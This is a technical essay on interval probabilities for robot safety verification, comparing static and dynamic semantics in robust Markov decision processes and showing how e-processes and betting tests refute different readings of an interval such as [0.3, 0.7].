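Being random for a forecast is a much weaker condition than having been generated by it. Tosses of a fair coin are random for [0.3, 0.7], and so also for the switching forecast, although the coin's probability of a one was never 0.3 or 0.7. Someone who could see the switch would soon notice the mismatch, because in 100 steps with the switch at 1, the forecast implies about 70 ones and the coin gives about 50, a gap of four standard deviations.

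For the interval [0, 1], the switching forecast is always 0 or 1, so it predicts each outcome with certainty. Yet every sequence is random for it, including the one that contradicts every prediction.

### Sequences that defeat every computable forecast

Intervals can still be needed when forecasts must be computable, even though a precise forecast can always take their place without that requirement. De Cooman and De Bock had already proved that some sequences are random for [0.3, 0.7] but not for any computable precise forecast. These sequences are also not random for any computable interval forecast whose widths all stay below 0.4 by some fixed margin.

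Such a sequence can arise if nature works against every forecasting algorithm. There are only countably many algorithms, so nature can give each one its own infinite list of steps. At each step on an algorithm's list, nature picks whichever probability, 0.3 or 0.7, is further from the algorithm's forecast, so the forecast is always off by at least 0.2. A bettor who knows the algorithm and its list can work out which probability nature will pick and get rich by betting against the forecast. This doesn't work against the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, because nature's probabilities always lie within it.

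Each outcome in this construction still has a precise probability. The sequence therefore shows that an engineer limited to algorithms may need an interval, but it does not show that there is no precise law beneath the interval. No implementable betting test can distinguish a process described only by the interval from one whose precise law changes in a way no algorithm can follow, because the interval and the switching forecast pass such tests on exactly the same sequences.

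Other arguments could still favour an imprecise law over a changing precise one, or the reverse. Fine thought of lower probabilities as propensities, or physical tendencies of a system, and believed that each step could have an inherently imprecise propensity. Fröhlich and Williamson find it unclear what such a propensity would mean for a data-generating process. A changing precise probability is easier to picture, but it is no easier to use if no algorithm can compute it.

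### Whether a user has to choose

The interval is the better choice for learning a model from data, whichever view is correct. Persiau and colleagues argue that learning the switching forecast would require learning the switch sequence, which has no finite description. A precise forecast that gives probability 1 to whatever happens next also fits every sequence, but nobody can know that forecast in advance. Learning an interval is far more realistic, especially because there is almost always a smallest interval for which a sequence is random.

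The choice also makes no difference to many calculations. Fröhlich and Williamson show that, for any event that depends on finitely many observations, Walley and Fine's model gives the same lower probability as the set of all independent sequences with probabilities in the credal set. This is the set of laws that oblivious choice allows. An engineer who believes in imprecise propensities and one who believes in hidden precise probabilities will therefore both get the earlier range of 0.42 to 0.58 for the robot's mistakes.

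Engineers who disagree about whether a precise law lies beneath the set may also disagree about what to investigate next. Sceptic sees only outcomes, but a robot can carry more sensors. Fröhlich and Williamson note that whether differences between cases stay hidden depends on which features the modeller records. If pedestrians step out more often when a crossing light is broken, a robot that records the state of the light may be able to replace [0.3, 0.7] with two narrower intervals. An engineer who thinks the interval is a complete description has no reason to look for such a feature. It seems wiser to keep looking, and to use the full interval in the safety check until one is found.

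The user has to decide whether the interval limits the probability at each encounter or only the long-run frequency. If it limits the probability at each encounter, the probability that 1,000 pedestrians in a row step out is at most 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. If it limits only the long-run frequency, it does not rule out such a run or make it improbable.

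## How the reading changes the number a verifier computes

What is likely to happen to a robot usually depends on its situation, and verifiers represent this with Markov chains. A Markov chain has a list of states and, for each state, one distribution over the next state, regardless of what came before. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions, so the distribution depends on both the current state and the robot's action. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state. Fixing such a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain, and a verifier can calculate how likely that chain is to reach a dangerous state.

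An interval Markov chain gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact probability. An interval MDP does the same for the transitions from each state under each action. Both are special cases of a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities may be any member of an uncertainty set. All three are world models in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues, but in these models the robot sees the state directly.

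### A worst-case calculation

Suppose the delivery robot tries to climb a kerb. On each attempt it tips over with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, slips back to where it started with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, or reaches the top with probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The engineer wants to know the upper probability that it eventually tips over.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find the worst distribution within such intervals. Each outcome starts at its lower bound, and here the lower bounds sum to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The remaining 0.4 goes to the outcomes in order, worst first, each up to its upper bound. Tipping over takes 0.2 and reaches 0.3. Slipping back takes the other 0.2 and reaches 0.4, and getting up stays at 0.3. The upper probability of eventually tipping over, x, is the same again after the robot slips back, so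 x = 0.3 + 0.4x, which gives x = 0.5.

This calculation leaves open whether nature has to use the same distribution on every attempt. Iyengar (2005) named the two possibilities in *Robust Dynamic Programming*. Under static semantics, nature picks one distribution for each state and action and has to use it every time that pair recurs. Under dynamic semantics, nature may pick again on each visit. Static semantics extends the fixed-member reading to models with several states, and dynamic semantics extends the step-by-step reading.

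Work on interval Markov chains makes much the same distinction under other names. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) compares a "once-and-for-all" and an "at-every-step" semantics. Under the once-and-for-all semantics, an interval chain stands for every ordinary Markov chain with the same states and with probabilities within the intervals. The at-every-step semantics also admits chains that split a state into several copies, with different probabilities at each copy. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a third version, the decision-process semantics, in which a player picks a distribution within the bounds at every step.

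### Where the choice makes no difference

For the kerb, the answer is 0.5 under either semantics. A robot that has slipped back faces the same future as before its first attempt, so the same distribution is still the worst, and allowing the distribution to change between attempts makes no difference to the answer.

Iyengar's lemma generalises this. As Suilen and colleagues restate it, the best policy has the same worst-case expected reward under static and dynamic semantics if the robot and nature both use stationary policies and the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, which means that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a stronger version for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. If the robot's policy is stationary, nature cannot lower the worst-case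 expected reward further by changing the probabilities over time, even if it sees the whole history and the robot's current action before choosing. This holds even if the uncertainty set isn't convex.

The proof treats nature as a decision maker with its own MDP. Nature's states are the robot's state-action pairs, and its actions at each pair are the distributions the uncertainty set allows there. With discounted rewards, such an MDP always has a stationary optimal policy, which for nature means one fixed distribution for each pair. Rectangularity is essential because nature's options at one pair would otherwise depend on its choices at another.

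Bart and colleagues proved the corresponding result for reachability in interval Markov chains. The highest and lowest probabilities that the chain ever enters a given set of states are the same under the once-and-for-all and at-every-step semantics. For every chain that the at-every-step semantics allows, they constructed two chains that the once-and-for-all semantics allows, one at least as likely to reach those states and one at most as likely. They knew of no earlier method for computing these probabilities under the at-every-step semantics, and their theorem showed that the existing once-and-for-all methods also work there.

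The agreement extends to waiting times. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, considered three definitions of an imprecise Markov chain: a set of ordinary chains with constant probabilities, a set of more general processes, and a betting game. All three give the same bounds on the probability of reaching a target and on the expected number of steps to reach it. Suppose the robot is at a crossing and has to wait another step whenever a pedestrian walks out, which happens with probability in [0.3, 0.7]. The expected number of steps before it leaves is between 1/0.7 and 1/0.3, or about 1.4 and 3.3, whether or not the probability can change from step to step.

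### Where a deadline changes the answer

Now suppose that a tram passes the crossing at the second step, so that leaving at exactly that step is dangerous. To do so, the robot has to stay once and then leave. Under static semantics, the same p applies both times, and the probability is

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²,

which is at most 0.25, at p = 0.5. Under dynamic semantics, the robot stays with probability p at the first step and q at the second, so the probability of leaving at exactly the second step is p(1 − q). This rises with p and falls with q, so its maximum is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49. A specification that caps the danger at 0.3 holds under static semantics and can fail under dynamic semantics.

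The results on reachability do not cover this event because the event depends on the time as well as the state. The robot is at the same crossing for both steps, but the worst distribution for the first step makes it likely to stay, and the worst for the second makes it likely to leave. If the tram comes at the third step, the upper probability is about 0.15 under the static reading and 0.34 under the dynamic one. If it comes at the fourth step or later, the dynamic value is 7/3 of the static one.

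The two semantics give the same bounds for some deadlines. The probability that the robot leaves within two steps lies between 0.51 and 0.91 under both, because lowering the chance of staying at either step raises this probability.

Verifiers often handle timed conditions by adding a counter to the state. Conditions on the order of events need a similar construction, which Suilen and colleagues call a product. Both constructions turn the question into one about reaching a particular state, so standard methods apply. But the crossing is now two states, "waiting at step one" and "waiting at step two". If each has its own interval, nature can use 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other and keep both values fixed throughout. The verifier then returns 0.49 even under static semantics, because the engineer switched readings by adding the counter.

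The finite-horizon version of Iyengar's result needs the same care, because the two semantics can differ when the model lacks a separate copy of the states for each step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) cites the result for rewards over a fixed number of steps as well as for discounted rewards. Grand-Clément applies his own results to a fixed number of steps only when the model has these copies. Suppose the robot earns 1 when it leaves the crossing and loses 1 a step later, and only the first two steps count. Its expected total reward is then the probability of leaving on the second step, which is at most 0.25 if the chance of leaving must be the same at both steps and at most 0.49 if it can change between them.

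### One interval or several

The robot that expects each pedestrian to do what the last one did makes a mistake whenever two successive observations differ. To represent this mistake in a Markov chain, the engineer needs a starting state and two more states that record whether the first observation was a 1 or a 0. The engineer would then naturally give each state the interval [0.3, 0.7] for the probability that the next observation is a 1.

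With three separate intervals, nature can make the second probability depend on the first observation, as under adaptive choice, and the verifier returns 0.70. Static semantics doesn't prevent this, because the chain visits no state twice before the outcome is determined. If the engineer writes the same parameter p into all three states, the probability is again 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.50.

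Bart and colleagues point out that interval Markov chains cannot express such dependencies between transitions, whereas parametric Markov chains can, because a parameter has the same value wherever it appears. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe how a rectangular uncertainty set loses these dependencies. If two states share one unknown distribution w from a set W, the uncertainty set contains only pairs of the form (w, w). The smallest rectangular set that covers these pairs is W × W, which also contains every pair of different distributions from W. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives shared parameters as one reason uncertainty about different states is often linked in applications.

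Under dynamic semantics, the effect of a shared parameter depends on what nature sees. Grand-Clément distinguishes a nature that picks the transition probabilities after seeing the current state from one that has to pick them before. If nature sees the state first, sharing has no effect, because nature can pick one value of p whenever the last observation was a 1 and another whenever it was a 0. If it has to choose first, it doesn't yet know the latest observation. The upper probability that two observations differ is then as follows:

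| Parameters in the model | Static | Dynamic, nature chooses before seeing the state | Dynamic, nature chooses after seeing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all three states | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| One for the first observation, another for the second | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| A separate one for each state | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The engineer can therefore get any of the three values derived earlier while still using static semantics. An instruction to "use static semantics" is ambiguous unless it also specifies which states share a parameter.

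Grand-Clément gives an extreme case in which p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the system earns 1 whenever two successive states are the same. If nature alternates between p = 0 and p = 1, every state differs from the last, so the system earns nothing. With any constant p, its expected reward is at least 0.5 at every step after the first.

Sharing a parameter doesn't always lower the bound. If the robot gets a penalty of 1 at each step where the latest observation is a 1, the worst case is p = 0.7 throughout, whether or not the states share a parameter. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version for models in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few unknown distributions, each chosen independently of the others. If rewards don't depend on the next state, a stationary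 policy has the same worst case under the model as under the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This result doesn't cover the robot's mistakes, because they depend on the change from one observation to the next.

This result limits Goyal and Grand-Clement's earlier claim that such mixtures are less conservative than rectangular sets. In their experiments, a robust policy based on the mixtures performed better than one based on a rectangular set. But their rewards did not depend on the next state, so that rectangular set can't have been the smallest one containing their model. The advantage must have come from a tighter description of the uncertainty, not from the links between states.

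### Robots that remember

A robot that learns from experience does not have a stationary policy, so Iyengar's lemma doesn't cover it. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one that succeeds with probability p and one that succeeds with probability 1 − p, where p is either 0 or 1. If p never changes, the robot guesses once, sees the result, and succeeds every time after that. If p can change before each attempt, past results don't help, and the best success rate the robot can guarantee is one half, by choosing at random.

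Under static semantics with the two candidates 0.3 and 0.7, the robot would soon learn which action is better and succeed about 70% of the time. Under dynamic semantics it could again guarantee only 50%. This difference disappears if the engineer makes the set convex by replacing the two candidates with the interval [0.3, 0.7], because p can then stay at 0.5, where neither action is better.

Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs. Each is a finite list of complete MDPs with the same states and actions, and one of those MDPs applies throughout. The best policy may need both memory and random choices. This model often suits a robot that may be in one of several buildings, but an engineer who verifies the model one state at a time will miss what the robot can learn.

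The number also depends on whether nature sees the robot's action before choosing. Suppose the robot has to guess whether the next pedestrian will step out. If nature sees the guess first, it can make the guess wrong with probability 0.7. If nature has to commit first, the robot can toss a coin and be right half the time. Bovy and colleagues give an example in which the robot sees everything and its best guaranteed reward is 30 if it moves first and 150 if nature does, with the rest of the model unchanged. This example suggests that an engineer should state the order of moves as well as rectangularity and static or dynamic semantics, which *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) lists as the assumptions about nature that matter.

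### When the robot cannot see the state

Robots often have to infer their state from a camera or another sensor. A partially observable MDP represents this by giving the robot observations instead of the state. One observation may fit several states, so the robot generally has to remember earlier observations, and its policy then violates the stationarity condition.

Bovy and colleagues show that static and dynamic semantics can then give different values even if the uncertainty is (s,a)-rectangular. In their example, the highest reward the agent can guarantee is 66⅔ under static semantics and 65½ under dynamic semantics. The dynamic value is lower because nature can adapt its later choices to what has already happened. The difference is under 2%, so the example doesn't show that the choice of semantics matters much in practice.

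They also describe intermediate cases, and call the rule that determines when nature's choice becomes permanent "stickiness". A delivery drone with a dented blade drifts with an unknown but constant probability, so nature's choice sticks from the start. Wind changes, so a probability that depends on it never sticks. In a third example, a city tries different positions for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones and eventually leaves them in place, so the probability of detection can vary at first and then becomes fixed. One drone may face all three kinds of uncertainty at once, so a single setting for the whole model seems too crude.

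According to Bovy and colleagues, published algorithms for these models make different assumptions about static and dynamic uncertainty, often implicitly. Two tools could therefore return different values for the same file and both be correct. Bovy and colleagues proved that a best guaranteed value always exists for a fixed number of steps, whatever the stickiness, but left the question open for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

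### What shared parameters cost

Rectangular sets are popular mainly because they are easy to compute with. The worst-case problem splits into a separate small problem for each state or state-action pair, and a verifier can solve these repeatedly until the values converge. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, worked out how hard this is for discounted rewards and uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, finding the worst-case value of a given stationary policy takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP, so a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

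In the larger class of s-rectangular sets, nature's choices may be linked across actions in the same state but not across states. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is then in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Pérez also shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for this decision would solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible was a long-standing open question when the paper appeared. This lower bound applies to finding a good policy, not to checking a given one.

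Once parameters can link different states, even checking a given stationary policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Grand-Clément's notes show that checking can be NP-hard even if all states share a single unknown distribution over the next state. The calculation is still easy for the robot's mistakes, because the shared distribution depends on one number, p. Bart and colleagues note that tools for parametric chains compute the probability as a formula in the parameters, such as 2p(1 − p), but that this is practical only for a few parameters.

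Choosing a better uncertainty set will not remove the problem. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the usual state-by-state recursion gives the right worst case, whatever the rewards are, only for s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets. Other sets need either restrictions on the rewards or a different method.

How hard the calculation is also depends on what the engineer wants to bound. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies robust regret, which is how far a policy may fall short of the best policy for whichever transition probabilities actually apply. For general sets defined by linear inequalities, finding the policy with the smallest robust regret is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. The paper also proves NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results for regret under rectangular uncertainty,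 so rectangularity doesn't guarantee that regret is easy to compute.

Under static semantics, an engineer with linked parameters can start with the rectangular version, because separating the parameters only adds possible models and so can't lower the worst-case error probability. If the specification allows the robot to be wrong with probability 0.75, the easily computed rectangular bound of 0.70 is enough. If it allows only 0.55, that bound is too high to show that the robot is safe, although the bound with one shared parameter is 0.50. The engineer then has to do the harder shared-parameter calculation and needs evidence that the states share a parameter.

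## Which data sequences refute which reading

An engineer who wants to use the lower bound from a shared parameter has to defend the claim that a single p governs every observation. Data can contradict that claim. They can also contradict the weaker claim that the probability stays in [0.3, 0.7] at each step, but it takes a different kind of log to do so. (The sensitivity reading plays no part here, because its range makes no claim about the pedestrians.)

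### Evidence as a bettor's capital

Sceptic again starts with a capital of 1 and can buy tickets on a 1 for 0.70 each or sell them for 0.30 each. Suppose she spends a third of her capital on tickets before every encounter. A 1 then multiplies her capital by 8/7, and a 0 multiplies it by 2/3. If the probability of a 1 is p, the expected multiplier is

(8/7)p + (2/3)(1 − p) = 2/3 + (10/21)p,

which equals 1 at p = 0.7 and is smaller for every other p in the interval. Her capital is therefore a test supermartingale. Under any law that keeps the probability in [0.3, 0.7], its expected next value is never above its present value.

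Sceptic rejects the interval when her capital reaches 20, a rule with an error rate of at most 5%. If she stops betting at that moment, her expected capital is still at most 1, so she ends up with 20 with probability at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality again, and it holds however long the run. She may therefore check her capital after every observation, whereas an ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, note that repeating ordinary tests as data arrive produces too many false rejections.

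Evidence is easier to add up on a logarithmic scale. One nat multiplies the capital by e, about 2.72, so the threshold of 20 is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

An e-process has to meet a looser condition. Its expected value must be at most 1 under every law in the hypothesis, no matter when one stops, so rejecting when it reaches 20 again has an error rate of at most 5%. This expectation is taken only from the start of the run, so after some histories an e-process may be expected to rise even though the hypothesis is true, whereas a test supermartingale never can be. Every test supermartingale is therefore an e-process, but the converse is false. Any sequential test with a 5% error rate corresponds to an e-process that equals 0 until the test rejects and 20 from then on.

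### Steady frequencies of 0.31 and 0.8

Suppose pedestrians step out with probability 0.31, independently each time. This law belongs to the set on both readings, so a valid test of either reading will reject that reading with probability at most 5%. The order of the outcomes still matters. If all 310 ones in 1,000 trials came first, Sceptic could stake all her capital on a 1 in each trial, multiply it by 1/0.7 each time, and pass 20 after nine bets.

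A steady 0.8 refutes both readings. The closest member of the interval is 0.7, and the fastest-growing bet multiplies Sceptic's capital by the ratio of the two probabilities of whatever happens. That is 0.8/0.7 for a 1 and 0.2/0.3 for a 0, exactly the bet with a third of her capital. Its average gain per observation is

0.8 ln(8/7) + 0.2 ln(2/3) ≈ 0.0257 nats.

Dividing 3.0 by this gives about 117 observations. On a log with exactly 80% ones, her capital is 19.3 after 115 observations and 21.9 after 120.

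That calculation assumes she knows the rate is 0.8. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, analyse a bettor who has to learn it. They test sets that contain every distribution within a fixed total-variation distance of a central one, such as the running example, which has centre 0.5 and radius 0.2. Their bettor estimates the current rate from past outcomes, plus one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0, and makes the best bet for that estimate. If the estimate lies inside the interval, she makes no bet.

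On every log of n binary observations, learning the bet from the data provably loses at most ln(n + 1) nats compared with the best fixed bet in hindsight. On a log with 80% ones, the evidence is therefore at least 0.0257n − ln(n + 1), which passes 3.0 at about n = 345. The actual loss may be smaller, but an engineer who didn't expect 0.8 should plan for a few hundred observations rather than 117. *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (2025) gives a related construction for any compact, convex set of distributions over finitely many outcomes. That construction also chooses each bet based on what would have worked on earlier observations.

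Sceptic's 117 is close to the best possible. By a lower bound in Saha and Ramdas's paper, a test with an error rate of at most 5% that is certain to reject eventually at a steady rate of 0.8 needs at least 116 observations on average, even if it is designed only for the fixed-member reading. Rates just outside the interval take far longer to detect. At 0.71 the average gain is about 0.00024 nats per observation, so the same lower bound is about 12,500 observations. For most safety purposes, though, the difference between 0.71 and 0.70 would hardly matter.

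Betting as the data arrive also catches failures that cancel out over time. Suppose pedestrians step out with probability 0.8 for 500 trials and then 0.2 for another 500. The overall frequency is about 0.5, which looks acceptable, but Sceptic will probably have rejected both readings before the change. Grob and colleagues make the same point about inflation forecasts, where forecasts that are too low in one period can hide forecasts that are too high in a later one.

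### Strict alternation

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … also has a frequency of 0.5. Sceptic can bet all her capital each time that the next observation will differ from the last, by buying tickets after a 0 and selling them after a 1. Each success multiplies her capital by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so she has 17.3 after eight bets and 24.8 after nine. Her first bet is on the second observation, so alternation refutes both readings after ten observations. Her 24.8 is the reciprocal of 0.040, the upper probability under adaptive choice that all ten observations alternate.

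Staking everything is reckless because one repeat would ruin her. If she puts half of her capital into this strategy and the rest into others, she can look for several patterns at once and needs only two more bets, eleven instead of nine.

The learning bettor of Saha and Ramdas misses the alternation because she tracks only the overall frequency. Her estimate never leaves the interval (it stays between 1/3 and 1/2 if the first observation is a 0), so she never bets and her capital stays at exactly 1. This is consistent with their bound on how much she loses by having to learn, which compares her only with the best fixed bet, because no fixed bet makes money on a log with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Their guarantee that she will eventually reject covers only i.i.d. data.

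Alternation refutes the fixed-member reading even faster. Ramdas and colleagues use it as an introductory example. Under any constant p, six alternating observations have probability at most (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. A rival model that assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two strictly alternating sequences gives the observations at least 32 times as much probability as any constant p does, so six observations are enough to refute the reading.

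### Why no supermartingale detects drift inside the interval

Now suppose that pedestrians step out with probability 0.35 in the first 500 trials and 0.65 in the next 500, and that the frequencies match. The log has 175 ones and then 325. A model with two rates gives it a higher likelihood than any single rate does. With H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy of one observation, the difference is

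1000 × [H(0.5) − H(0.35)] ≈ 1000 × (0.6931 − 0.6474) ≈ 45.7 nats.

This looks like overwhelming evidence against a constant p, yet Sceptic cannot collect any of it with the bets described so far.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let M(h) be the capital after history h. To be a supermartingale under the i.i.d. law with probability p, it has to satisfy

p M(h, 1) + (1 − p) M(h, 0) ≤ M(h)

after every history that can occur. Under every p in [0.3, 0.7], every finite history can occur. A test that is valid for all these i.i.d. laws must therefore satisfy the inequality after every history, for every p in the interval. Nothing in the inequality refers to which p applied earlier. If nature uses 0.35 for 500 steps and then 0.65, the capital still has no expected gain at any step, and it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

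Ramdas and colleagues prove this in general using fork-convexity. A fork-convex combination of two laws follows the first law up to some time, then either continues with it or switches to the conditional probabilities of the second, with weights that may depend on what has happened so far. The fork-convex hull of a set of laws contains every law that can be built from its members in finitely many such steps, and the closed hull also contains the limits. They show that a non-negative supermartingale under every law in a set is also a supermartingale under every law in the set's closed hull.

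Ramdas and colleagues note that fork-convexity is similar to rectangularity. In the running example, the closed fork-convex hull of the i.i.d. laws is also the set of laws allowed by the adaptive step-by-step reading. An engineer who uses a supermartingale to test for a constant p is therefore testing only the step-by-step reading.

If p may be anything between 0 and 1, the closed hull contains every law on binary sequences. Letting p approach 1 in the inequality gives M(h, 1) ≤ M(h), and letting it approach 0 gives M(h, 0) ≤ M(h), so the capital can never rise, even on data with an obvious pattern.

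### An e-process that detects the drift

Ramdas and colleagues avoid this by having Sceptic open a separate account for each p and bet in it against that p alone, at that p's exact odds. Her evidence is the lowest balance among the accounts. If the true p is 0.4, the lowest balance never exceeds the balance of the 0.4 account, which has an expected value of at most 1 whenever she stops. The same holds for any other p, so the lowest balance is an e-process for the fixed-member reading.

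The lowest balance is not a supermartingale, because a different account can become the lowest as data arrive. For example, suppose a model predicts exactly 0, 1, 0, 1, …. After 0, 1, 0, the lowest account is the one for p = 1/3, with a balance of 1/[(1/3)(2/3)²] = 6.75. If the next observation is 1, the lowest account becomes the one for p = 1/2, with a balance of 16. If it is 0, every balance drops to 0. Under p = 1/2, the expected next value of the lowest balance is therefore 8, which is higher than 6.75. Calculated from the start, its expected value after four observations is 16 × 1/16 = 1, which is still within the limit.

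In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) call a process "anytime valid" if its guarantee holds when the data-generating process is fixed at the start, and "adaptively anytime valid" if the guarantee holds even when the data-generating process changes over time. The lowest account has only the first, weaker guarantee, which is why it can detect drift.

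For drift, Ramdas and colleagues suggest a model that predicts each observation from the running frequency and starts counting afresh after a hypothetical change. It considers changes after 2, 4, 8, … observations and divides the starting capital among them, with a share of 6/(π²k²) for a change after 2ᵏ. The nearest candidate to the true change at 500 is 512. For the log that drifts from 0.35 to 0.65, the evidence at trial 1,000 adds up as follows:

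| Item | Nats |
|---|---|
| Two rates instead of one, with the change at 500 | 45.7 |
| Placing the change at 512 | −2.2 |
| Estimating two rates | −6.7 |
| Share of capital for a change at 512 | −4.9 |
| Evidence left | about 32 |

Thirty-two nats corresponds to a capital of nearly 10¹⁴. On a log that follows these frequencies closely, Sceptic's capital passes 20 at about trial 605. If she had known both rates and the time of the change, she would have needed only 17 trials after it. Not knowing them delays her by about 90 trials, which seems tolerable.

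The same e-process is not a valid test of the step-by-step reading, because the drifting law is consistent with that reading and makes the e-process exceed 20 almost every time.

When an account reaches 20, Sceptic rules out its value of p, and rejects the fixed-member reading once no values are left. In the drifting log, the first 500 trials support values near 0.35, but later trials rule them out. Ramdas and colleagues add that a value can stay ruled out even if its account later falls below 20, which may end the test slightly sooner.

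### The change-point simulations

The paper's main e-process uses a different rival model, a Markov chain in which the probability of a 1 depends on the previous observation. The paper tests it on 5,000 coin flips with a 0.1 probability of heads, followed by 5,000 with a 0.4 probability. During the first half, the evidence shrank roughly in proportion to 1/t because the chain had to be estimated. Although the flips were independent, the evidence grew exponentially after the change and ended above 10²⁰.

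A change in the rate looks like dependence when the two halves of the log are pooled. Most heads occur in the second half, where the next flip is also more likely to be heads. Over the whole log, 34% of flips after heads are heads, compared with 22% of flips after tails. The best Markov chain therefore gains about 69 nats over a single rate. A model with a separate rate for each half would gain about 633, so the Markov chain captures only a small part of the evidence against a single rate.

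On the drift from 0.35 to 0.65, that small part is not enough, because the best Markov chain gains about 4 nats by trial 1,000 and estimating the chain loses about 7. The simulation is good evidence that an e-process can detect a change it was not designed for, but the result depends heavily on the size of the change and the length of the log.

Another of their simulations shows that whether the evidence grows depends on the kind of drift. A source repeated its last outcome with a probability that fell slowly towards 1/2, and the evidence kept growing even though the long-run frequencies were those of a fair coin. When the same shrinking bias favoured 1s instead of repeats, the evidence did not grow.

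The e-process can also miss a fixed pattern. If a sequence repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, 0 and 1 follow each symbol equally often, so a first-order Markov chain fits the sequence no better than a fair coin does, and the evidence shrinks to zero. A bettor who looks back two steps can predict every outcome and refutes both readings after nine bets. Ramdas and colleagues recommend dividing the capital among chains that look back one step, two steps, and so on.

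A test on real data clearly rejected the hypothesis that rainy and dry days in North London are exchangeable. It rained on 59% of the 4,404 days tested. If the model's interval for the probability of rain is [0.3, 0.7], this result rules out the fixed-member reading, even though 59% is well inside the interval. It doesn't settle the step-by-step reading, which would fail only if the probability of rain on some day, given the earlier weather, was above 0.7 or below 0.3.

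Stopping late can lose evidence. If the coin in the main simulation kept its new rate of 0.4 forever, the Markov evidence would eventually fall back to zero, because a single rate would fit the growing log better and better. A test that stops when the evidence reaches 20 is unaffected. For someone who reports evidence at the end of a project, Ramdas and colleagues offer an adjusted version that never falls. The adjustment is small, reducing a peak of 10²⁰ to about 10¹⁷.

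### No cleverer test of the step-by-step reading

E-processes make it possible to detect drift under the fixed-member reading, but they don't give a stronger test of the step-by-step reading than products of one-step bets do. Clerico (2026) proved this in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* for hypotheses that put the same restriction on each new observation, whatever came before. For every e-process, there is a product of one-step bets, each chosen based on past observations, that is at least as large on every sequence at every time. The product therefore rejects no later than the e-process does.

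For the running example, the one-step bets multiply the capital by

1 + λ(x − 0.7) with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/0.7, or 1 − λ(x − 0.3) with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/0.7,

where x is the next observation. These are exactly Sceptic's options of buying λ tickets at 0.70 or selling λ tickets at 0.30, per unit of capital. Searching for better tests of the step-by-step reading therefore means searching for better rules to choose λ, and nothing else.

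Clerico also shows that, for finitely many outcomes, replacing the one-step set with its convex hull doesn't change its e-processes. So if the engineer has only two candidates, 0.3 and 0.7, and the probability may switch between them at each step, no data can distinguish the pair from the whole interval. If the same one applies at every step, a steady frequency of 0.5 refutes the pair after about 35 observations but doesn't refute the fixed-member reading of the interval.

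### The order of refutation

Every i.i.d. law with p in [0.3, 0.7] is also an adaptive law. A valid test of the step-by-step reading is therefore also valid for the fixed-member reading, and data that refute the first refute the second too. The converse does not hold, since the drifting log refutes the fixed-member reading but not the step-by-step reading. An engineer who finds drift can adopt the step-by-step reading and keep the same interval, but one who finds a steady frequency of 0.8 has to change the interval.

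Oblivious choice lies between the two readings, and data can separate it from both. Suppose 70% of neighbouring observations differ, as when the probability of a 1 is 0.3 after a 1 and 0.7 after a 0. Adaptive choice allows this. Under oblivious choice two neighbours differ with probability at most 0.58, so Sceptic can split the log into separate pairs and bet before each pair that its two members will differ. Her average gain is

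0.7 ln(0.7/0.58) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.42) ≈ 0.031 nats per pair,

which takes her to 20 after about 98 pairs.

The bettor has to bet on both members of a pair at once. If she could also act between them, her capital would have to satisfy the supermartingale inequality after every observation, and the test would again be powerless. Vovk's tests of exchangeability, which Ramdas and colleagues discuss, restrict the bettor in a similar way. She sees only a summary of how unusual each observation is, and has to decide when to stop without looking at the raw data.

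The table gives the approximate number of observations after which a bettor who knows what to look for can reject each version of [0.3, 0.7]. A dash means the version allows the sequence, so a valid test rejects that version with probability at most 5%.

| Log | Fixed member | Oblivious choice | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.31 | – | – | – |
| 0.35 for 500 trials, then 0.65 | 517 | – | – |
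| 70% of neighbours differ | 38 | 196 | – |
| Steady 0.8 | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| Strict alternation | 6 | 10 | 10 |

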